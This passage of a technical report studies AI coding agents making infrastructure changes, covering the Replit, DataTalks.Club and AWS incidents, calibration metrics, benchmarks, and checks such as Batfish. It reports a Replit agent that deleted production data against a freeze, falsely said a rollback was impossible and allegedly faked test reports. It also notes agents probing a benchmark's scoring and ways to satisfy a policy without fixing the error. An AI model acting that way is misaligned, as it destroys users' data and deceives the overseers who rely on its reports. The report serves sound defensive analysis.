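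The cause of the agent's action is hard to establish. Fortune (2025) reports that, when Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorised commands and had panicked when database queries came back empty. A model generates such an explanation after the event, in the same way as any other text, so it is weak evidence of the cause. The empty results are a more useful clue. They may have led the agent to treat the database as if it held nothing of value, but no published log confirms this.

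The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway and it worked, he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, lists database changes among the things a rollback reverses. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

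The rollback claim was a confident error. The agent lacked the relevant information but made a false statement without expressing doubt, and only a direct test exposed it. The claim could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's statements.

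On 17 July, he also posted that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and that it had lied about a unit test, a small automatic check of the code. If his description is accurate, these were false reports of success. His posts can't show whether the agent intended to deceive, and missing documentation explains the rollback claim without any such intent.

The deletion itself fits the idea of honest error less well, because the agent acted against an explicit order. The agent also had too much access, because development work and live data shared one database, which SaaStr says its team had never expected. The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, which the platform could not enforce. Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible". Replit then began to separate the development and live databases,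 gave the agent access to the missing documentation and started work on a mode that lets users plan without touching live code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev is an engineer who runs the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata, he describes losing the platform's production database. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent advised him to keep the new site's infrastructure separate, but he put it in the course platform's Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent did express doubt here, so training doesn't suppress it altogether.

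Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers and left that file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent, and the agent started to build a second copy. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, asked about it and cancelled the run, but the agent had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. While it worked, he copied an archive containing the old state file to the new computer and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the resources. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which Grigorev didn't notice. It then wrote that it could not complete the deletion and would run `terraform destroy` instead, arguing that this would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created the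 resources.

This command deletes everything listed in the state file. Before the swap, the file presumably listed only the duplicates, so the agent's argument would have been sound. After the swap, it listed the course platform's production infrastructure, and the command deleted all of it, including the database, the private network and the load balancers.

Grigorev discovered the loss when he found the course platform down. He asked the agent where the database was, and it correctly answered that the database was gone. The agent had made its confident error earlier, when it explained why the command made sense. Grigorev found that explanation logical, and many reviewers would have too, because it didn't mention the file that contained the flaw.

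The small setup mistake on a new laptop that Fortune (2026) blames for the loss produced only duplicates by itself. The loss also required the agent to swap the file and run a destructive command without checking what it covered, and Grigorev to allow it. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy, which would have included the production database, and waits for someone to type "yes". The timeline on alexeyondata mentions an auto-approve command, which skips that wait.

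Grigorev also had not switched on deletion protection, which blocks deletion of a database until someone turns the protection off. He had no tested backups outside Terraform's control, and the automatic backups disappeared along with the database. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his console and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. The platform had two and a half years of students' work, and one table in its database held 1,943,200 rows.

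Grigorev blames himself for delegating these commands, and he did override good advice and let the agent run them unreviewed. Still, this is the clearest example of a confidently wrong configuration change among the three incidents. The agent had permission to delete resources and an instruction about which ones to delete, but it was wrong about which ones its command would delete. The account comes only from Grigorev, but he has little obvious reason to invent details that make him look careless.

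### Amazon Web Services, December 2025

The evidence is much thinner for an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The main report, the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, relies on unnamed sources, including employees. They said that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes in mid-December, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, saying the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions.

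| Point | Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Kiro's action | Deleting and recreating the environment | No confirmation or denial |
| Cause | Engineers let the agent act without intervening | A misconfigured role, which counts as user error |
| Second approval | The engineers didn't need one, although they normally would | Peer review for production access is now mandatory |

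Amazon argues that the same misconfigured role could have caused trouble with any developer tool or with manual work. That is a fair point about permissions, but an engineer working by hand might not have chosen to delete the environment. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Someone may have approved the action or configured Kiro not to ask, but neither Amazon nor the newspaper makes clear which.

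The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says the new safeguards are hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim of user error. This objection is weak because peer review is also a standard remedy for human mistakes. Amazon's statements about a second incident are harder to reconcile with each other. The company first told the Financial Times that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its rebuttal, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the second event affected only an internal system.

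Neither side has described the engineer's exact request, the information Kiro worked from or what it reported afterwards. The interruption presumably exposed the problem. Deleting and rebuilding an environment can be a sensible repair when nobody is using it, so the decision would be a confident error only if Kiro was wrong about what depended on the environment. The public evidence can't establish this. It does support excessive permission, which Amazon gives as the cause. Both accounts also point to the same missing safeguard, required approval by a second person before the change reached production.

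## Measuring how often a system is wrong and whether its confidence means anything

An operator has to test an AI system on many changes with known correct outcomes and count the failures to find out how often it is wrong. The same test can show whether the system's confidence is useful, which depends on how well calibrated it is and whether wrong changes get lower confidence scores than right ones.

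### Building a test set from past changes

Most companies already have the records they need to test how often an AI system is wrong. Their ticket systems hold the requests, and their version control or device backups hold the configuration before and after each change. An engineer restores the earlier configuration in an emulator or a spare cloud account, gives the AI system the original request, and runs tests on the result. The test set should include changes that the company later had to undo, since a set of only successful changes leaves out the hard cases.

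It helps if test cases keep the wording of the original ticket. According to *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026), benchmarks for infrastructure as code usually start from a request that an expert has spelled out, whereas real requests are often vague or mistaken. *FaulT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of network troubleshooting from unreliable user tickets, includes some scenarios in which the network has no fault. A company's test set also needs cases where nothing should be changed, because without them a system that always changes something would do well.

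The engineer's own edit makes a poor answer key, because other edits might have worked as well or better. Twabi, Ding and Kondo (2026), in *NetAgentBench*, instead define success as a set of conditions on the final state of the network, each of which is true or false. For the database rule, the conditions might be:

- The reporting service can connect to the database.
- A guest address, such as 10.90.0.15, cannot.
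- Applications that could connect before still can.
- No other firewall rule has changed.

The last three are invariants, which take more work because nobody wrote them in the ticket. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their network benchmark tests for unwanted behaviour only where the request explicitly prohibits it, so a configuration could pass every test and still break a connection elsewhere. An engineer can narrow this gap by recording which connections work before the change and checking them again afterwards. Past outages are another good source of invariants, since each one probably broke a condition that somebody could write down.

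Twabi and colleagues also apply the agent's commands a second time and recheck the conditions, because automation tools often reapply a configuration. In their example, one command stops a router from exchanging routing messages on every interface, and the next restores them on one interface. This is harmless on a new router, but on a working one the brief interruption can break the connection to a neighbouring router.

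Building a set of test tasks takes time. For *SWE-InfraBench*, Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues (2026) made 100 tasks from 34 existing infrastructure projects. For each task, they removed a block of working code, had a language model draft the request and the tests, and confirmed that the original code passed. Experts then reviewed every task. An engineer could produce about five good tasks a day, so a set of 300 would take one person roughly 60 working days.

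The tests must stay hidden from the system. If engineers adjust its instructions until it passes, they also need tasks they haven't used for tuning. Liu and colleagues vary the addresses, interfaces and other settings in each task, so that a model can't succeed just by repeating a configuration from its training data.

### Text similarity and successful deployment

A cheaper method is to compare the AI's configuration with the engineer's text. NetConfEval, a network benchmark from 2024, relied largely on comparisons with reference answers. Liu and colleagues calculated a text score alongside their tests of network behaviour, which makes it possible to see how far the two differ. Their text score is an F1 score:

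F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*P* is the share of the agent's changes that appear in the reference configuration, and *R* is the share of the reference that the agent reproduced. The table covers 480 tasks for each setting. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures and excludes runs in which the agent submitted without trying to configure anything.

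| Model | Thinking | Text score | Passes all tests | Wrong share of submitted work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Off | 0.508 | 4.6% | 72% |
| Qwen3 8B | On | 0.582 | 9.4% | 83% |
| Qwen3 32B | Off | 0.684 | 23.3% | 71% |
| Qwen3 32B | On | 0.682 | 42.1% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Off | 0.759 | 65.6% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | On | 0.739 | 79.4% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Off | 0.796 | 85.2% | 4% |
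| DeepSeek V4 Pro | On | 0.692 | 73.8% | 12% |

Qwen3 32B without thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro with thinking have almost the same text score, but they pass 23% and 74% of tasks, respectively. Thinking lowers DeepSeek V4 Flash's text score but raises its pass rate by 14 points. Text similarity can also make a dangerous mistake look trivial. The wrong database rule, which has 10.0.0.0/8 instead of 10.20.4.0/24, differs from the right one by only a few characters.

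Successful deployment is a better sign that a file is correct, but still a weak one. Zhang and colleagues used error messages to help models fix templates that would not deploy. More templates then deployed, but only 25.2% of the results matched what the user wanted and only 8.4% passed the security checks. In tests by Vargas and colleagues, 77.8% of the files from WizardCoder 33B, a small open model, passed Terraform's validation, but none of its files in the security comparison passed the Checkov scanner. Its validation rate was close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so a company choosing a model by that rate would have seen little difference between the two.

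### Benchmark results from 2025 and 2026

Scores on infrastructure code have risen a lot since 2024. That year, GPT-4 solved 19.36% of the Terraform tasks in the benchmark IaC-Eval at the first attempt, compared with 86.6% of a set of Python problems. Jouini repaired and updated part of IaC-Eval, and GPT-5.4 solved 62.4% of the new version. Some of the rise comes from the repairs, which removed faulty tests that had rejected correct answers. The new version has only 186 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4 is wide, from 55% to 69%. GPT-4o, an older model, solved 70.4% at the first attempt when it could look up documentation, and 84.4% when it could also retry after error messages, so the tools around a model can matter more than how new it is.

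Tarasova and colleagues tested edits to existing code, which are closer to daily work. The best of their 20 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34% of the tasks on the first attempt. When the models could retry with the error messages from a failed attempt, the best result was 65%. That figure probably overstates how well they would do in real use, because the error messages sometimes contained the values that the tests expected. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

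Incident repair is harder to test because the system is already broken and may keep changing. AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks from 2025, put faults into running cloud systems and scored how agents handled them. Later benchmarks require more than a quick fix. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 combinations of agent software and model three attempts at each of 12 tasks, such as recovering a crashed machine or correcting a scheduler. It checked whether the service worked, whether the repair survived a restart, and whether the agent had cleaned up after itself.

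The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on function, 80.9% of those on durability and 38.9% of those on cleanup. Not every task had all three kinds of check, so these rates don't all cover the same tasks. Even so, an operator who checked only whether the service was working again would have missed most of the unfinished work. The researchers also had a language model review 16,511 recorded commands for dangerous actions. It flagged 27, including destructive shortcuts and attempts to probe the scoring system.

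*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents as they continuously look after a live system through about 60 overlapping faults, many of them due to code or configuration changes. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. Agents often located a fault but almost never finished repairing it while it was still active. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) keeps real open-source applications under sustained load during 20 repair tasks and checks whether the system stays stable and the repair is safe.

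| Source | Task | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Jouini | Write Terraform, 186 tasks | With documentation but not the test text: 70.4% at first attempt, 84.4% with retries |
| Tarasova and colleagues | Edit existing cloud code, 100 tasks | 34% at first attempt, 65% with feedback |
| Liu and colleagues | Configure an emulated network, 480 tasks | 85.2% |
| Gao and colleagues | Repair and operate infrastructure, 12 tasks | 77.8% of attempts perfect |
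| Tian and colleagues | Keep a live system running, about 60 faults per run | 41.3 out of 100 |

The rows aren't comparable because the tasks and scoring differ. Averages that give partial credit can hide failures. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 96% of the individual tests on average but passed every test on only 85% of tasks, and a network change that meets most of its conditions can still cause an outage. Scores that count only the best of several attempts are also misleading for unattended work, because nobody is there to pick the best one.

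These results are useful for choosing a model and learning which kinds of failure to expect. But a company needs its own test set to measure its own error rate, because its requests, tools and network differ from those in the benchmark.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

An operator with a test set can also ask the system for a probability that each change is right. For change *i*, let *cᵢ* be the stated confidence, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the change is right and 0 if it is wrong.

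Calibration error compares stated confidence with results. The usual method sorts the changes into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The formula for expected calibration error (ECE) compares the share of changes in each bin *b* that were right with their average stated confidence. Bin *b* holds n_b of the *N* changes.

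The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. A system that says 100% for every right change and 0% for every wrong one scores 0.

Suppose a system makes 200 changes, states 95% confidence in each, and gets 170 right. All the changes fall into one bin, so the calibration error is simply the gap between 95% and 85%, or 10 points. The 170 right changes each contribute (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the Brier score, and the 30 wrong ones each contribute (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025:

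Brier = (170 × 0.0025 + 30 × 0.9025) / 200 = 0.1375

If the system had reported 85% confidence for every change, its calibration error would be zero and its Brier score 0.1275. The operator would know how often the changes were right on average, but couldn't use the confidence to tell which 30 were wrong, because it would be the same for every change.

Suppose a second system also gets 170 of 200 changes right, but states 96% confidence in 150 changes, of which 144 are right, and 52% in the other 50, of which 26 are right. Its calibration error is also zero, and its Brier score is lower, at 0.0912. More usefully, an engineer who reviewed only the 50 low-confidence changes would see 24 of the 30 mistakes.

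Researchers measure this ability to separate right changes from wrong ones with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right change has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5, as does any system that always reports the same confidence. The second system scores 0.82.

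With 170 right out of 200, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 79% to 89%. That is enough to reject the claim of 95%, but it would take more tests to distinguish a system that is right 83% of the time from one that is right 87% of the time.

### Experiments on agents' confidence

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one agent write a fix for each of 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, running on the same model, read each fix and the surrounding code and estimated the probability that the fix was correct.

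| Model | Average stated chance of success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident, and their confidence figures hardly separated good fixes from bad ones. These were hard programming tasks, so the gap between confidence and results would probably be smaller on routine configuration changes, where success is more common. The low AUROC is the greater worry, because the operator can't correct it by rescaling the figures.

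Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the GPT results, fitting a curve from stated confidence to the observed success rate. This reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58 because the curve always rises and so leaves the order of the confidence figures unchanged. The recalibrated figures match the success rate on average but are nearly useless for choosing which fixes to review.

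Telling the second agent to look for bugs, instead of asking it whether the fix was correct, reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. Claude's AUROC also rose from 0.55 to 0.64, but with only 100 tasks, that increase could be due to chance. Each review cost $0.52 instead of $0.23, which is little compared with the cost of an outage.

In one case, an agent had added a missing field to a search query. The ordinary reviewer gave the fix an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later step would still drop the field from the results, and gave it 25%. The fix failed. The ordinary reviewer had stopped checking once the edit looked plausible.

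*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) is a little more encouraging. It also finds that stated confidence exceeds actual success, but concludes that confidence is still useful for ranking cases. The two studies used different tasks and methods, so an operator should measure the AUROC on the company's own changes before relying on either result. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), tools that retrieve evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident, so an agent that has found an outdated wiki page may be more certain than one that has found nothing.

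Training may make an agent's confidence more reliable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent for predicting whether the whole task will succeed, instead of whether its latest step looks right. The paper reports that even a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal of the outcome. This is promising for configuration work, where every step can look right while the whole change is wrong. However, most companies buy their models and can't retrain them this way.

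An agent's behaviour may be more informative than its stated confidence scores. In the network tests by Liu and colleagues, an agent ended a task by submitting its work, in effect claiming it was finished. When DeepSeek V4 Pro without thinking submitted its work, the configuration was right 96% of the time, compared with only about half the time when it ran out of its 20 turns without submitting. When Qwen3 8B with thinking submitted its work, the configuration was right just 17% of the time. The reliability of a completion report therefore varies widely between models, and operators can measure it only by counting outcomes.

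### Repeated runs, second models and thresholds

An operator can run the same request several times and check whether the answers match, instead of asking the system for a confidence score. The operator should compare the resulting configurations or their behaviour, since two differently worded files can do the same thing. If one answer would open the database to 256 addresses and another to 16 million, someone should review them before either change proceeds.

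Matching answers are weaker evidence. Tarasova and colleagues ran each of their tasks five times on several models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 28.8% of attempts. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance, the share of tasks with at least one success in five would be

1 − (1 − 0.288)⁵ ≈ 82%

The actual figure was 41%. When the model failed a task on the first run, it often failed again on the second or third. The runs may have failed in different ways, which comparing them would reveal, but a model with a consistent false belief would give the same wrong answer each time.

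Even models from different companies can share errors. They learn from much of the same public text, and if a request leaves out the guest network, none of them can get that information from it. Suppose three models are each wrong on 15% of changes. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together on 0.15³, or about 0.3%, of changes. But if missing information causes two-thirds of each model's errors and misleads all three on the same changes, they will be wrong together on at least 10%.

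Chauhan provides some evidence of this overlap. Even with feedback from the scanner after each attempt, the three models failed on 35 of their 150 Terraform repairs. If failures at that rate were independent, all three models would be expected to fail together on fewer than one of the 50 files, but they did so on four. The two weaker models fixed nothing that the strongest one missed. Still, the models' results differed on 16 files, which a reviewer comparing the answers would have had good reason to examine.

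Kaddour and colleagues found a more extreme case when they had the three models estimate their chances of success before starting work. The models agreed on whether the task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were right. All three tended to overestimate their chances, so their agreement mostly reflected this shared bias. When told to find bugs, they agreed in only 44% of cases, and 38% of those agreements were right. Agreement between models therefore shouldn't count as approval, though disagreement is a useful warning.

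Another option is to let the system act only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and pass everything else to a person. To evaluate a threshold, an operator needs to know the share of changes the system still handles and the error rate among them. For the second system above, a 90% threshold leaves it with 150 of the 200 changes, and 6 of those are wrong. The error rate falls from 15% to 4%, and people handle a quarter of the changes.

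No threshold helps with the first system, which states 95% confidence every time. Any threshold below 95% lets all 30 mistakes through, and any threshold above it sends every change to a person. Real agents may be closer to this system. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, ordinary reviews rated 72% of the failed fixes at 70% confidence or higher. Instructions to hunt for bugs reduced that share to 45%, so a threshold of 70% would still have let nearly half the failures through.

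Abstaining also works badly if the threshold is chosen using the same test results that the operator uses to judge it. With enough thresholds to choose from, one will look good by luck. The operator can test more fairly by setting the threshold on one group of past changes and measuring the error rate on another.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system completes 300 independent test changes without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

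(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

At 95% confidence, 300 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 1%, but the true rate could still be close to 1%. A team that makes 1,000 changes a month could therefore still face about ten wrong ones each month. When no trial fails, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

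This calculation needs independent trials. Suppose the 300 changes consist of ten basic tasks, each with 30 variations of names and addresses. If the variations of a task always succeed or fail together, the operator has only ten independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. The correct limit will usually be between these two figures. The variants that Liu and colleagues made protect well against memorised answers, but their 480 tasks come from 96 templates and contain less information than 480 independent tasks would.

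A record is also only as reliable as the checks behind it, because in live operation a clean record means that nobody noticed a failure. If monitoring catches half of all wrong changes, 300 changes without a known failure are compatible with an error rate of about 2%.

Many teams would struggle to estimate how many AI errors they miss. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* gives further results from Splunk's October 2026 survey, in which only 58% of respondents said they could reliably catch a model's invented answers. The survey didn't test this, so the true share could well be lower. About half said their monitoring tools weren't built to watch AI, and 38% said their organisation hadn't decided who is responsible for a misbehaving agent. Meanwhile, 62% frequently rely on agents to work out why a system broke. An invented diagnosis could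 lead such a team to blame the wrong change and leave the faulty one recorded as a success.

Even a carefully checked record applies only to the system that produced it. Gao and colleagues found differences of more than 25 points between models running in the same agent software. They excluded services that switch between models without notice, because the results couldn't be attributed to a known model. Smaller changes can matter too. DeepSeek V4 Pro's pass rate in the network tests fell from 85% to 74% with its thinking mode on, partly because it sometimes stopped after a formatting error. A company should therefore stay on one model version where the vendor allows it, and repeat its tests after any change to the model, the instructions or the tools. After a minor update, the earlier results are still a reason to expect similar ones, but the company has to restart its count of clean trials.

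New kinds of change cause the same problem even when the system stays the same. If 288 of the 300 clean trials were edits to name records and 12 were firewall changes, the 1% limit applies to that mixture. For firewall changes alone, 12 clean trials still allow a failure rate of up to 22% at 95% confidence.

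## Checking a proposed change before it is applied

Even an AI system with a good test record will propose some wrong changes, so a company also needs to check each change before applying it. Programs can do much of this checking, and their results don't depend on how confident the AI sounds. They differ mainly in how much they check. Checking one file takes seconds, while checking the whole network's behaviour catches more errors but takes more effort to set up and maintain.

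| Check | What it reads | Result for the database rule |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and schema | The edited file and the list of settings the tool accepts | Passes |
| Plan | The files and the resources that already exist | Passes, with one rule to add and none to delete |
| Policy as code | The plan and the company's written rules | Fails a limit on the width of address ranges |
| Reachability analysis | The configurations of all devices, and the invariants | Fails, because a guest address can reach the database |
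| Digital twin | A model or emulation of the network | Fails if someone tests from the guest network |

### Syntax, schema and plan

A syntax check confirms that the tool can read the file. A schema lists the settings a tool or device accepts and the type of value each takes. A schema check therefore also rejects a misspelled setting or an impossible range such as 10.20.4.0/42 (an IPv4 address has only 32 bits). The agent's 10.0.0.0/8 passes because it is a valid range. Both checks are still worth running first, because they are quick and their error messages usually point to the faulty line.

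The plan covers more, and would have shown that the website's servers and the DataTalks.Club database were going to be removed. It also prints the database rule's source range, 10.0.0.0/8, but only a reader who knows the right range would notice the mistake.

Terraform can export a plan as structured data, and a short program can stop any plan that deletes or replaces a database, so a person doesn't have to read every plan in full. This works well for destructive changes because the type of action is itself a warning. It works less well for a rule that opens too much access, because the rule looks like any other addition.

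Plans leave out resources that the tool doesn't manage, such as a firewall rule that someone created by hand in the web portal. They can't show values that the cloud provider assigns only during the change, such as a new machine's address. A plan can go out of date within minutes if someone else changes the same resources. The owner should therefore approve the exact plan that passed the checks, and the tool should apply that plan instead of calculating a new one.

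### Policy as code

A policy here is a small program that checks a plan and either accepts it or lists what is wrong. Open Policy Agent is a free tool commonly used to write and run such programs. A company's policy might reject any rule for a database port if the number after the slash is below 20, so the largest range that passes holds 2³²⁻²⁰ = 4,096 addresses. This policy would reject the agent's /8 and accept the /24 it should have used.

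This limit is only a rough substitute for the real requirement. If the agent had mistakenly chosen 10.90.4.0/24, the rule would have passed because that range holds only 256 addresses, even though all of them belong to guests. A second policy could reject any range that overlaps the guest network. Two ranges overlap if they share all the leading bits that the wider one fixes. The agent's range, 10.0.0.0/8, fixes only the first 8 bits, and the guest network, 10.90.0.0/16, begins with the same 8, so the policy would reject the rule. It would also reject 10.90.4.0/24. Somebody would need to update the policy whenever the guest network gets new addresses.

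An agent that can retry may satisfy a policy without correcting its mistake. If a check rejects its range as too wide, the agent could submit 4,096 /20 ranges that together cover the same /8, and each one would pass the width limit. A policy should therefore count all the addresses a change admits. The agent would more plausibly try 10.20.0.0/20, which keeps guests out but still admits 16 times as many addresses as the reporting service needs.

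Policies also reject some correct changes. For example, a rule that opens the name server to 10.0.0.0/8 is probably right, because every machine in the company may need it. If a policy rejects this rule, somebody has to write an exception, and a policy with too many exceptions protects very little.

A policy that checks only the new rule can't determine how it will interact with existing ones. Firewalls usually apply the first rule that matches a packet, so a rule that blocks guests from the database still protects it only if it comes before the agent's new rule. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11,088 access-control lists, which are ordered lists of rules that permit or deny traffic, on a university campus network. In 37.7% of them, some rules matched some of the same packets but took opposite actions. Many of these conflicts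 were ordinary exceptions to a general rule, but 18.6% of the lists had conflicts even when such exceptions were excluded.

### Reachability analysis

Whether guests can reach the database depends on every device between the two, so a full check has to read all of their configurations. Reachability analysis does this by calculating where packets would go. Batfish is a well-documented tool for the job. Fogel, Fung and colleagues, in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, introduced it in 2015, and Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, describe how it has changed since. The current version works in four steps:

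1. Batfish translates the configuration files of all devices into one common format, because each manufacturer has its own language.
2. It simulates how the devices exchange routes and repeats the calculation until no route changes. This produces a forwarding table for each device, which determines where the device sends a packet for any destination.
3. It builds a graph of the possible paths. Each link in the graph has a label for the set of packets that can pass along it, given the forwarding tables and the firewall rules.
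4. It starts with the packets of interest at their source and moves them through the graph, keeping at each link only those that the label allows. When nothing more changes, the set at the destination contains every packet that can get there.

To test an invariant, an engineer asks for packets that would violate it. Suppose the database has the address 10.30.0.5 and accepts connections on port 5432. Let *G* be all packets from guest addresses to that address and port, and let *A* be all packets that the firewall accepts. If the routes lead guests' packets to the firewall and nothing blocks them on the way, guests cannot reach the database only if

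G ∩ A = ∅

which means that no packet belongs to both sets. The correct rule admits packets from 10.20.4.0/24, which shares no addresses with the guest network, so the invariant holds. With the agent's rule, every guest address falls within 10.0.0.0/8, and G ∩ A is the whole of *G*. Batfish takes a packet from this set and returns it as a counterexample, for instance one from 10.90.0.15 to 10.30.0.5 on port 5432. It can also trace the packet's path and show which rule let it through, so the engineer learns where the mistake is.

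Batfish stores each set of packets as a binary decision diagram, a series of yes-or-no questions about the bits in a packet's header that skips any bit that makes no difference. Testing whether an address belongs to 10.90.0.0/16 takes 16 questions, because the other 16 bits can have any value. This is faster than trying every packet, since 2¹⁶ guest addresses and 2¹⁶ possible source ports make about 4.3 billion combinations for this one database port. Brown and colleagues needed 261 variables to describe a packet in any network, and at most six more for the real networks they tested, which had between 75 and 2,735 devices. The analysis finishes in minutes even with thousands of devices.

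Reachability analysis also catches problems caused by a combination of settings, which a policy on a single rule would miss. Suppose a misconfigured router replaces guests' source addresses with 10.20.4.9 as their packets leave the guest network. The correct /24 rule would then let guests in, even though it passes both policies. Batfish models this kind of address translation and would find the path.

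A company has good reason to run both checks, because the reachability check can also pass a rule that the width limit rejects. If a filter next to the guest network already blocks all traffic to internal addresses, the agent's /8 rule breaks no invariant and passes the reachability check. The width limit would still correctly reject the rule, because applying it would leave the database dependent on a single filter.

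### When the intent or the model is wrong

A reachability check proves a statement about a model of the network. The proof is of little use if that statement doesn't match what the company wanted, or if the real devices behave differently from the model.

Intent is hard to state precisely. Brown and colleagues give the example that one set of hosts "should reach" another, which could mean that every host in the first set must reach every host in the second, or only that at least one host in the first must reach one in the second. "Guests cannot reach the database" is clearer but doesn't address indirect access. A guest who opens the company's website may cause it to query the database, yet the guest's phone sends no packet to the database. The check would pass, and only the owner can decide whether that is acceptable. A strict statement can also produce too many violations. For example, packets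 with forged source addresses may fail to reach a service because a switch rightly drops them, and a long list of such results can hide a real error.

Some checks work even when operators specify little or nothing about what the network should do. By default, the original Batfish tested whether a packet arrives by every available path or by none. Fogel and colleagues give an example based on a real university network, in which a router had two equally good routes to a private network, but one led to a router that discarded the packets. Some connections would have worked and others failed, with no obvious pattern. The researchers ran their default checks on two large university networks whose operators knew of no faults. The checks found many violations, most of which the operators confirmed as errors.

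A before-and-after comparison, as in the test set, doesn't need a stated intent either. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues, 2026) uses Batfish to extract a list of conditions from a healthy network, such as which address ranges each router can and cannot reach. Its networks yielded about 12,700 conditions each on average. For the database rule, such a comparison would show an engineer that the guest network has gained access to the database, even if the engineer had never thought about guests. But the method treats any mistake already in the network as intended, and a large change can produce more differences than anyone will read.

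Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that Batfish can't catch bugs in a router's own software and that it covers only the conditions the operator supplies, such as which links are working. The number of possible conditions grows quickly. For one of the universities, the researchers tested 199 single-interface failures, and testing every pair would have taken 199 × 198 / 2 = 19,701 runs. Batfish also doesn't support every setting, but it warns the user when it finds one it doesn't support.

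Most of the inaccuracies Brown and colleagues encountered came from undocumented behaviour. For instance, manufacturers don't document what a router does with incoming routes when its configuration refers to an undefined filter. The Batfish team builds small test networks with real router software and compares their results with the model's every day. The team found that an imperfect model can still expose serious errors, partly because many useful checks, such as whether two devices have the same address, barely depend on how the model handles routing.

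The objection therefore casts more doubt on a pass than on a failure. A failure comes with a counterexample, a specific packet that an engineer can try in an emulator, so a false alarm takes some time to rule out. A false pass gives the engineer no packet to test.

### Trial on a digital twin

A digital twin can be a model, like the one in Batfish, or an emulation that runs the manufacturers' own router software on ordinary servers. Because an emulation runs the real software, it reproduces undocumented behaviour and covers every feature the software supports. That coverage matters because missing features are the reason operators most often give for not using verification tools, according to a survey cited in *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026). However, each run of an emulation covers only one set of conditions. A run can show that guests stay blocked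 when all links are working, but some model-based tools can prove that they stay blocked if any single link fails.

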